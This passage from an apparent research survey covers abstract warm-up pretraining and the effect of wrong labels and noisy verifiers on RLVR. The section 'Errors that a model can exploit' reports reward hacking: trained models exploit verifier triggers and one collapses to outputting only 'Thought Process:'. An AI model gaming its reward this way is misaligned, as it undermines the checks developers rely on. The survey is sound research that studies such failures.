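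The measure for larger models was the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over all tokens. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model would have a perplexity of 11 if it always split its probability equally among 11 tokens, one of which was correct.

The warm-up tasks for these models were sorting a list, removing its duplicates, and merging two lists. The table's last column gives the share of the ordinary data that a warmed-up model needed to match one without a warm-up.

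| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary data | Ordinary tokens | Warm-up tokens | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 billion | Web text | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| About 0.1 billion | Code | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| About 0.1 billion | Informal mathematics | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |
| 1.3 billion | Web text | 6.6 billion | 82 million | 66% |
| 1.3 billion | Code | 10.5 billion | 82 million | 75% |

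In the first row, 2.1 million abstract tokens replaced almost 300 million tokens of web text. When abstract tokens were added without reducing the ordinary data, 2 to 4 million of them lowered the loss on all three kinds of data. The smaller figure is between 0.1% and 0.3% of the ordinary data. The 1.3-billion-parameter models saved a smaller share, and their warm-up was about 1% of the ordinary data. The web-text models of both sizes were trained on only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual rule of thumb, and the warm-up may help more in such a short run.

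*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a rule sets each cell's next state from its neighbors. Each training sequence uses a new random rule, which the model has to infer from the earlier grids. After a warm-up on 164 million tokens of these sequences, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text reached a perplexity about 6% lower than the same model without a warm-up. In a smaller model, this warm-up also worked better than one on ten times as much ordinary text.

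A warm-up may also make a model less sensitive to noisy text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) corrupted the pretraining text to different degrees. With a warm-up of 65 million tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model reached the usual final loss on up to 49% less text, and the relative gains were larger with more noise. The noise was in running text, so the result does not show how wrong answers to problems would affect a warmed-up model.

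### Attention and MLP layers

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. Jiang and colleagues tested which kind of layer was responsible for the benefit by keeping the warmed-up weights in one kind and resetting those in the other to random values.

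Keeping only the warmed-up attention layers gave the largest gain for code without comments, while keeping only the MLP layers worked best for natural language. The small web-text model needed 55% of the text when both were kept but 42% with only the MLP layers, so the warmed-up attention weights had reduced the gain. Keeping both worked best for commented code and informal mathematics.

The result for language is odd, because researchers generally think that MLP layers store facts, and the warm-up sequences contain none. It also conflicts with what Lee and colleagues found. In their models, most of the benefit for both web text and code came from the attention layers, and keeping the MLP weights made the results on web text worse. The two teams used different warm-up data, which may explain the conflict. But it is too early to say that abstract data train "reasoning" in the attention layers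 and leave the MLP layers free to store knowledge.

Both teams ruled out the possibility that a warm-up helps only by giving the weights a convenient size. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes, most of the benefit disappeared.

### Mixing symbolic data with text

A warm-up uses symbolic data only at the start of training. In their March 2026 paper on Reasoning Core, Sileo and colleagues instead mixed symbolic data with the text throughout training. Their data were also closer to ordinary problems, and included logic, planning and equation problems whose answers external solvers had checked. Where reasoning traces were available, half of the examples included them.

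The researchers trained new 56-million-parameter models on 500 million tokens of ordinary data (either web text or a synthetic corpus) plus 50 to 500 million tokens from Reasoning Core. They also added the problems to the instruction data for a small pretrained model. In all three cases, the additions lowered the loss on the answers to 15 reasoning tasks and slightly lowered the loss on the ordinary data. Adding 250 million tokens, which made the mixture one-third symbolic, seemed to work best.

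That mixture also gave the model 50% more training, so some of the gain could come from training for longer. There was no comparison in which the extra tokens were ordinary text. The team measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answers rather than how often they gave those answers, because models this small often fail to follow the instructions.

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested timing directly in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. They gave a 135-million-parameter model stack training before language pretraining, at one of three points during it, or afterward. They then fine-tuned the model on questions that require several facts. Stack training helped most before language pretraining, less during it, and not at all afterward. This fits the poor results Sileo and colleagues got from adding Procedural Warmup to the training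 of a pretrained model.

Shinnick and colleagues conclude that a warm-up is far better than mixing. But in their middle conditions, they paused language training for a block of stack problems, whereas Reasoning Core was used in a steady mixture. A warm-up still needs to be compared with a steady mixture, ideally using the same symbolic data in both.

### Larger models and longer training

If a warm-up gives only a head start, longer training should erase the advantage. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main warm-up was about 1 billion tokens of brackets that may interleave, as in ( [ ) ]. The experiments used four mixtures of pretraining data and ten benchmarks covering reading, science, common sense and word prediction.

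After 21 billion tokens of pretraining, the average gain was 0.8 points for the models with 0.5 billion parameters, 1.4 for those with 1 billion and 1.3 for those with 3 billion. A warm-up of the same length on ordinary text changed these averages by at most 0.4 points, so the extra training steps do not explain the gain.

The benefit lasted. On one mixture, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 after 100 billion tokens with a warm-up and 64.7 without one, a lead about as large as at 21 billion tokens. With the warm-up, it reached 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without a warm-up was at 62.0 after 84 billion. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the lead averaged only 0.6 points but was 1.0 at the last measurement. Larger models may need a warm-up less, or this one may have trained too briefly for its size.

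The warm-up helped less, or not at all, on some mixtures. On the Olmo 3 mixture, it lowered the average by 0.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and made no difference for the 3-billion one, and the team could not find out why. Removing the web text from another mixture, which left only code and mathematics, reduced the gain from 1.9 points to 0.2. Raising the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17% left the gain intact, so mathematical text does not seem to provide the same benefit as the brackets.

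The biggest failure was duplicate removal, which lowered the average score of the 3-billion-parameter models by 7.2 points, even though it had been one of the best tasks for Jiang and colleagues. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 500 times as many warm-up tokens as the earlier study used for its small models, and Jiang and colleagues had found that too much training on this task makes transfer worse. The result is a good reason to limit training on duplicate removal, but it does not refute the earlier finding that the task can help.

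### Grammar or retrieval

Yamaguchi and colleagues reject a 2025 suggestion by Hu and colleagues that brackets help because they nest as clauses do, which gives the model a head start on grammar. The table gives the Yamaguchi team's results for 3-billion-parameter models as changes from no warm-up, averaged over the four mixtures. In the grammar test, the model must prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. In the retrieval test, a text repeats a list of nouns, and a lower loss is better.

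| Warm-up task | Ten benchmarks (points) | Grammar (points) | Retrieval (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers that show the pairs | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Cellular automata have no grammar, yet they helped about as much as brackets. The grammar scores also fluctuated during training, and the bracket warm-up produced a grammar gain larger than these fluctuations in only one of 12 combinations of model size and mixture. Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the model learns long-range retrieval from a warm-up, rather than grammar. The three helpful tasks all require the model to find a particular earlier position, whereas removing duplicates only requires it to detect whether a number has appeared before.

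Their case against grammar is stronger than their case for retrieval. The retrieval score covers the whole text, including the first appearance of the list, so a model that predicts text better in general will also score better. When the team repeated one 3-billion-parameter experiment from different random starting points, the benchmark gain was between 1.7 and 1.9 points in all three runs, but retrieval got slightly worse in one.

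Another doubt comes from a variant of the stack task in which Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, where "pop" removes the oldest item. The sequence A B C pop D then leaves B C D. The model still has to copy items from particular earlier positions, but small models with this warm-up did worse on multi-step questions than models with none. One possible reason is that with a queue, the model can count the pops, skip that many items and copy the rest, while with a stack it has to work out which item each pop removes.

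### Lower loss and better reasoning

The loss weights every token equally. In "Ana has 11 coins, so Cy has 6", only the two numbers depend on the arithmetic. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting words like "coins", but learning arithmetic may barely lower it, because few tokens in web text depend on a calculation.

The experiments show that a model's ability can change while its loss stays about the same. In Shinnick and colleagues' smaller model, the stack warm-up raised the F1 score on MuSiQue's multi-step questions by 3.9 points, although the loss on ordinary text barely changed. The model improved on questions in which each step needs the previous answer, but not consistently on questions that compare separate facts. The queue warm-up made the answers worse, again with little change in the loss.

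In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) warmed up a 254-million-parameter model on formal proofs, then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of text. Its final perplexity was 11.07, the same as after a bracket warm-up and 1% below the 11.18 of a model with no warm-up. But on 17 simple language tasks, including changing word forms and editing strings, the proof model averaged 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for the bracket model and 77.3% without a warm-up. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because each figure comes from a single run and the team kept only tasks on which at least one warmed-up model had reached 80%. They did not test reasoning in natural language.

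A lower loss can also bring little improvement in reasoning. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 1.6-billion-parameter models on GSM8K word problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the warmed-up model solved 37.9% and the model without the warm-up solved 36.6%. The warm-up helped much more on BigBench-Lite, a broader set of tasks, where it raised the score with four attempts from 25.9% to 36.5%. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on two commonsense tests rose by less than a point.

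Both teams hope that models can learn to reason from abstract data first and pick up knowledge from text later. The results support a more modest claim, that a model starting from random weights can learn something useful for language from sequences that contain no facts. So far, what it learns looks more like tracking symbols than deduction, and in the largest study the warm-up helped little without web text.

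The model may not need exact answers to learn it. In another variant of the stack task, Shinnick and colleagues kept the right items in each answer but shuffled them, which made most of the answers wrong. This warm-up worked nearly as well as the original on HotpotQA and a little less well on MuSiQue.

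## What wrong answers cost in training

Wrong answers should matter more in RLVR than in a warm-up, because the only signal the model gets in RLVR is whether its final answer is judged correct. Published results range from almost no harm to complete collapse. Much of this variation comes from the kind of error each team introduced.

### Random verifier errors

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, independently for each response. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a, so the gap between them is

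(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones receive 0.1, a gap of 0.7. A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. If the gap is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, wrong responses receive more reward on average than correct ones.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a quarter of the attempts at the coin problem are correct, this verifier accepts 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5% of all attempts, and the standard deviation is about 0.447. In a large group, correct attempts get an average advantage of +1.18 and wrong ones get −0.39, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under a perfect verifier. Training still pushes the model toward correct answers, but about a third less strongly.

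*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole training run. In its mathematical model, training with any positive gap eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with perfect rewards, but takes longer. A gap of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. At a gap of zero the model makes no systematic progress, and below zero it gets steadily worse. In experiments on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, training changed direction at zero, as predicted.

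Real training runs stop long before the model has finished learning, so slower learning usually means a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments, the score was 20.8 with clean rewards. With a gap of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The gap therefore doesn't fully account for the effect of the kind of error.

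Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters how errors are grouped. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each and scored it on 90 others. In one condition, they reversed every test result for every attempt at a problem with a fixed probability p. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the advantages, so the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one. The clean score was 0.890. With 20% noise the score was within a point of that, with 30% it was about 2 points lower, and with 40% or more it fell substantially.

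Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage than reversing whole groups. At a rate of only 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. A likely reason is that when all eight attempts in a group are correct, reversing one gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65, whereas reversing all eight keeps the rewards equal and produces no update.

These results are less reassuring than the paper's title. The test used only 90 problems and a few runs per setting, so the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so a problem scored wrongly on one pass was probably scored correctly on the next. They note that a verifier that consistently made the same errors would behave differently.

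### A fixed wrong label

A wrong reference answer is a persistent error. Suppose the dataset lists 7 for the coin problem, but the correct answer is 6. Of eight attempts, two end in 6, three in 7 and three in other numbers. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. The three attempts that match the wrong label each get a normalized reward of about +1.29, while the two correct ones get about −0.77, the same as the attempts that are wrong in other ways.

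On this problem, the verifier rejects every correct attempt and accepts half of the six wrong ones, so the gap is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The verifier rewards the answer 7 every time the problem comes up. The model can still improve overall if enough other problems have correct labels, because all the problems update the same parameters.

A wrong label can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model produces that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model produces it and inactive if it doesn't. The distinction also applies to faulty generators. A contradictory Futoshiki puzzle that no response can satisfy only wastes attempts, but a stored answer of 4 for −2² can teach the model the wrong convention.

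Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. Inactive wrong labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and active ones were wrong answers from its current attempts. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests.

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
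| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model gained more than 11 points when 90% of the labels were inactive, even though only 80 usable problems remained. It ended up worse than before training when 90% were active. The active condition is harsher than most real datasets because Yang and colleagues kept choosing new wrong answers to match the model's current outputs.

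### Errors that a model can exploit

A verifier's errors can also depend on a feature of the response that the model controls. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks built with Reasoning Gym. With a normal verifier, the trained model solved 85.6% of problems. When the verifier also accepted wrong responses that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted wrong responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because doing so earned too little reward.

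Similar failures occur even when no one plants a trigger. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model served as the verifier and tended to accept responses that only began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty responses. The verifier's error rate before training poorly predicts such failures, because a flaw that affects few responses at first can affect nearly all of them once the model learns to exploit it.

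Many natural errors are milder. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. In another study, a checker rejected correct mathematical answers because of their format. The model trained with that checker scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected those rejections.

### Gains from random rewards

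*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, makes the boldest case for tolerating errors. They trained Qwen models on labels that were all supposed to be wrong. According to Zhu and Kang, the models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by up to 24 points and came within 5 points of the scores from training on correct labels. Even rewards assigned at random helped. Shao and colleagues suggested that training drew out useful habits from pretraining, such as working through a problem in code.

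A random reward carries no information about correctness, but training on it with GRPO can still shift a model in a consistent direction. GRPO's clipping rule limits how far one update can move a token's probability, usually to within 20% of its previous value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping blocks decreases below 0.68 but never blocks an increase. Random rewards therefore tend to make the token more likely. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the increases and decreases roughly cancel. On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps if its preferences are mostly right.

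*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. According to Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the 2025 paper argues that random rewards do less harm to an accurate model because it produces few wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. Under either account, the gain depends on what the model could do beforehand.

### Memorized test problems

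Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had been trained on MATH-500 problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included MATH-500 problems.

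Wu and colleagues then needed problems that the model could not have seen, and a generator was the obvious source. Their dataset, RandomCalculation, consists of random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, built from the integers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Many answers are long decimals that the model would almost never get exactly right, so an all-or-nothing reward would teach it little. They used a graded reward instead, where x is the response and y the correct answer:

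reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|x − y|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|x − y| / |y|, 1)

If the correct answer is 100 and the model writes 100.4, it earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.002 = 0.798. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |y| to avoid division by zero.)

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

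Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from an artificially low starting score. The base Qwen models do much worse on questions in the standard chat format, which they had not been trained on. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the models back to their scores without that format.

The experiment shows that random rewards do not work everywhere, but it does not isolate memorization as the reason, because RandomCalculation is both new to the model and a different, harder task. A model that is good at competition algebra may be poor at long decimal arithmetic, in which case random rewards would have few useful behaviors to strengthen.

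In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated novelty from difficulty by looking for tests that a model could not have memorized but could often solve within several attempts. One was the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither of their models could complete any of its truncated problems word for word. The table gives accuracy in percent after training with different rewards. "Format" means a reward only for putting the answer in the required format.

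| Model | Test | Before | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KOR-Bench, Counterfactual | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
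| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KOR-Bench, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |

Incorrect rewards more than doubled Qwen's score on the Operation problems, which is the clearest evidence that memorization is not the whole explanation. Llama's gain on those problems was almost the same with the format reward as with incorrect rewards, so it learned little beyond the format from incorrect rewards. The format reward also accounts for most of Qwen's gain from incorrect rewards on MATH-500. Correct rewards did best in every row, usually by a wide margin.

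Mao and colleagues also found that random rewards improved scores on problems no model could have memorized. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with random rewards and tested them on newly generated word problems. A little midtraining made the model gain much more from these rewards. To rule out differences in the responses as the cause, they trained two versions, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When trained on the earlier version's responses, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs and the later version gained 4.5. When trained on the later version's responses, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

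In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A model that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The training cannot have taught mathematics, since it included neither problems nor correct answers. A developer would still need correct answers to identify the best run.

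*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account by identifying layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which assumes part of what the paper is meant to explain. Memorization probably contributes to the MATH-500 results, but random rewards can also draw out abilities a model already has.

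### Wrong labels that were right

Zhu and Kang raised a simpler objection, that many of the "wrong" labels were correct. For these labels, Shao and colleagues had used answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the reference. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that eight were correct but had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent expression.

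The researchers cleaned the dataset to remove labels that were supposed to be wrong but were actually correct. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, and a program compared the label with the list. A second GPT-5 check looked for equivalent answers that the program had missed. The researchers also inspected samples by hand and corrected the instructions when they found mistakes. They found no mistakes in a final sample of 100. The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

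Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered its score by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on the AIME and 8.5 points on the AMC, an easier competition than the AIME. The results were similar to or slightly worse than those from a format reward. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems that the model could solve. The trained model beat the untrained one when each had one attempt, but with more attempts it fell behind by up to 6.1 points. Zhu and Kang attribute this to the labels being the model's own mistakes, which it could easily repeat. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Most of that reward came from answers it already tended to give, so training did little to encourage others.

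Random labels did even more harm. When the label for each problem was a random integer from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. This is surprising because most such labels should be inactive. A possible explanation for the harm is that a single accidental match among 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.87.

Zhu and Kang go too far in calling the earlier findings of robustness invalid. Their experiment refutes the claim that training on entirely wrong labels is nearly as good as training on correct ones. But even the model trained with every label wrong did better than the untrained one on single attempts, and cleaning the labels cannot affect gains from random rewards, which do not use labels.

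### How far the results conflict

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, seem to contradict Zhu and Kang. They replaced a share of the correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did about as well as with clean labels. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with 70% wrong labels. With 50% wrong labels, Llama models got worse on the same subjects, and a Qwen model got worse on graph problems from Reasoning Gym.

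The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | How the error arises | Model and task | Share affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Rewards reversed for a whole group, drawn afresh each time | Qwen3-8B, code | 30% | About 2 points below clean |
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed label, the model's own wrong answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 10% | 1.5 points below clean |
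| Zhu and Kang | Fixed label, the model's own wrong answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 100% | 8.5 to 10 points below clean |
| Rahman and colleagues | Fixed label, the model's most frequent wrong answer | Qwen models, mathematics and science | 70% | Still better than untrained |
| Rahman and colleagues | Fixed label, the model's most frequent wrong answer | Llama models, mathematics and science | 50% | Clearly worse than clean |
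| Yang and colleagues | Changing label, a current wrong answer | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 90% | Worse than untrained |

The two studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Zhu and Kang measure the loss against clean training, while Rahman and colleagues found that at 70% noise the models kept gains over their starting point. The same model can show both results. The studies are also close at low noise, since a loss of 1.5 points could easily count as "close to the clean rewards".

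Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so every correctly labeled problem could teach the model something. In an unfiltered dataset, many correct labels belong to problems that the model always or never solves, and these do nothing to offset the wrong labels. Without this filtering, damage might appear at a lower noise rate.

Rahman and colleagues also found that Qwen models learned almost as much on mathematics from eight problems as from 2,048, which helps explain the tolerance for wrong labels. With 70% of 2,048 labels wrong, over 600 problems still have correct labels, far more than these models seem to need. The same reasoning would explain how Yang and colleagues' model gained from 80 usable problems. If so, wrong labels do harm mainly by teaching mistakes, much less by reducing the amount of good data.

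Llama models seem to pick up those mistakes more readily. On mathematics, their reward during training rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests they were memorizing whatever answer earned a reward. Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast from work by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for some questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed.

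The difference between the two model families is probably not fixed, since a Qwen model also failed on graph problems. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to how well pretraining covered the subject. This matters for computed data because generators often produce tasks that are rare in ordinary text. A share of wrong labels that does little harm in competition mathematics, which pretraining covers well, may still harm training on an unfamiliar puzzle.

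The effect of wrong answers also varies with training settings. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which randomly reversing rewards lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The researchers had left out clipping, and in a short test, restoring it recovered about 6 points. So no single percentage of wrong answers is safe for every model, task and setup.

### Human errors in database questions

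Most of these experiments used manufactured errors, but Zhu and Kang's work on BIRD's database questions tests errors that people made. They corrected 372 of the 600 sampled items, then trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, on the original 600 and on the corrected version. The reward was 1 if the model's query returned the same result as the reference query, 0 if it did not, and −1 if the answer lacked the required tags.

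The test set was 498 other BIRD questions, 161 of which the company Arcwise had corrected. Models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected data. Wrong labels lowered the scores of even the largest models.

This is the most direct evidence of how much natural label errors hurt training, and it fits the mathematics results reasonably well. With 62% of labels wrong, the loss was about as large as with 100% wrong labels in mathematics. Human mistakes may be more harmful because they follow patterns. An annotator who misreads one column of a database will probably misread it in several questions, and the model can learn the misreading as a rule. The corrected training data might also resemble the corrected test in style, which would exaggerate the gain.

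These figures do not apply to datasets with fewer errors. Judging by the mathematics experiments, an error rate of about 11%, like HumanEval's, would lower scores by a point or two.

### Correcting for noise

If errors are random and their rates are known, a simple formula removes the bias from the reward:

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.7, about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, about −0.14. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and a wrong one averages 0.

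GRPO would undo this correction because it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any shift or rescaling applied equally to the whole group. The correction has to enter elsewhere in the algorithm, and several teams have proposed ways to do that.

The formula, however it is applied, also fails when wrong labels stay the same throughout training. Its error rates describe the dataset as a whole, so knowing that 10% of the labels are wrong does not identify which ones.

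Zhu and Kang tested one correction of this type, by Cai and colleagues, and gave it the true noise rates, which a developer would not normally know. They also tested four other variants of GRPO that change the clipping, the normalization or the choice of problems. With half of the labels wrong, none of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. On BIRD, models trained with Cai and colleagues' method scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data.

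Yang and colleagues instead try to find and replace the wrong labels during training. Early on, they noticed, the model's most common answer becomes more accurate on wrongly labeled problems as well as on correctly labeled ones, because what it learns from the good labels carries over. Their method, Online Label Refinement, uses this as follows:

1. The model trains on the original labels for several passes through the data.
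2. For each problem, the program records the model's most common answer on each pass and the share of attempts that gave it.
3. If that share has been rising fast enough, and the current most common answer is also the one that has led most often so far, the answer replaces the label.
4. Otherwise the original label stays.

With half of the labels wrong, the method raised the average on the six mathematics tests from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive labels and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. More than 90% of the replacement labels were correct. Dropping the original labels and rewarding the most common answer from the start gave 36.9%, so the noisy labels still helped.

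The method depends on the correct answer becoming the most common one. Yang and colleagues' proof assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label. That assumption fails when the wrong label is the model's most common mistake. With 90% active labels, the method raised the score only from 21.7% to 25.1%, about the level of the untrained model. The main tests used artificial errors in mathematics, and human errors like those in BIRD could be harder for the method to handle, because an ambiguous question may mislead the model the same way it misled the annotator.

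Rahman and colleagues prepare the model before RLVR instead of correcting the labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning traces. After this preparation, the model improved under RLVR even with 70% wrong labels, whereas the standard instruction-tuned Llama model did not improve. At this noise level, fine-tuning on the traces without the extra pretraining brought no meaningful gain. The extra pretraining is a lot of compute to use if the only problem is a faulty dataset.

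Correcting the answers has the most consistent support, since it helped with rejected mathematical answers, manufactured wrong labels and BIRD. Computed data are also easier to correct. People had to correct BIRD one item at a time, but a developer who finds a mistake in a generator can fix the program once and regenerate every affected problem.

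## Whether the reasoning steps must be correct

Repairing a generator can make its final answers correct, but in supervised fine-tuning the model also learns from the steps that lead to them. Computed data have an advantage here because a program can print each operation as it solves a problem, so the steps are as reliable as the answer. The question is whether a model gains more from correct steps than from wrong steps or from the answer alone.

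### Solver traces and bare answers

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, found a large benefit from training on correct traces. Their program does arithmetic by the usual school methods and produces a trace by recording each variable whenever its value changes. For 5 + 6, the trace lists the two digits, their sum and the carried 1. They trained Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 examples per task, with either full traces or only answers. The models trained on traces were more accurate on every task, most clearly on multiplication and on finding the median of a list, even though they went through the data only ten times and the answer-only models went through it 100 times.

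Sileo and colleagues got the opposite result with Reasoning Core. For parsing problems, their traces followed the Earley parser, an algorithm that works out how a grammar could have produced a sentence. For problems about finding routes through networks, the traces listed every point that a standard search algorithm explored and every distance it updated. All of these steps were correct, but models trained on them did consistently worse than models trained on short answers, both on a development set of reasoning tasks and at predicting web text. They still did worse when the amount of training was matched and when the traces were shortened.

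Havrilla and Iyer tested models on new problems of the same kind, where imitating the recorded steps leads to the answer, whereas Sileo and colleagues measured transfer to other tasks, few of which require updating a table of distances. Sileo and colleagues suggest that seeing how a route takes shape in a network transfers better than seeing the solver's bookkeeping. They do not conclude that worked steps are harmful in general, and they tested no model above 3 billion parameters.

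### Traces from the wrong maze

A trace could also help for reasons unrelated to its content, such as by giving the model more text to write before it answers. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by giving models traces from other problems.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a search algorithm that keeps an open list of cells it could explore next. It always picks the cell with the lowest value of

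f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the steps remaining. Here h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell that is 7 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, has f = 7 + 5 = 12. Once A* has explored a cell, it moves the cell to a closed list. The trace records each of these operations, and the final path comes after it.

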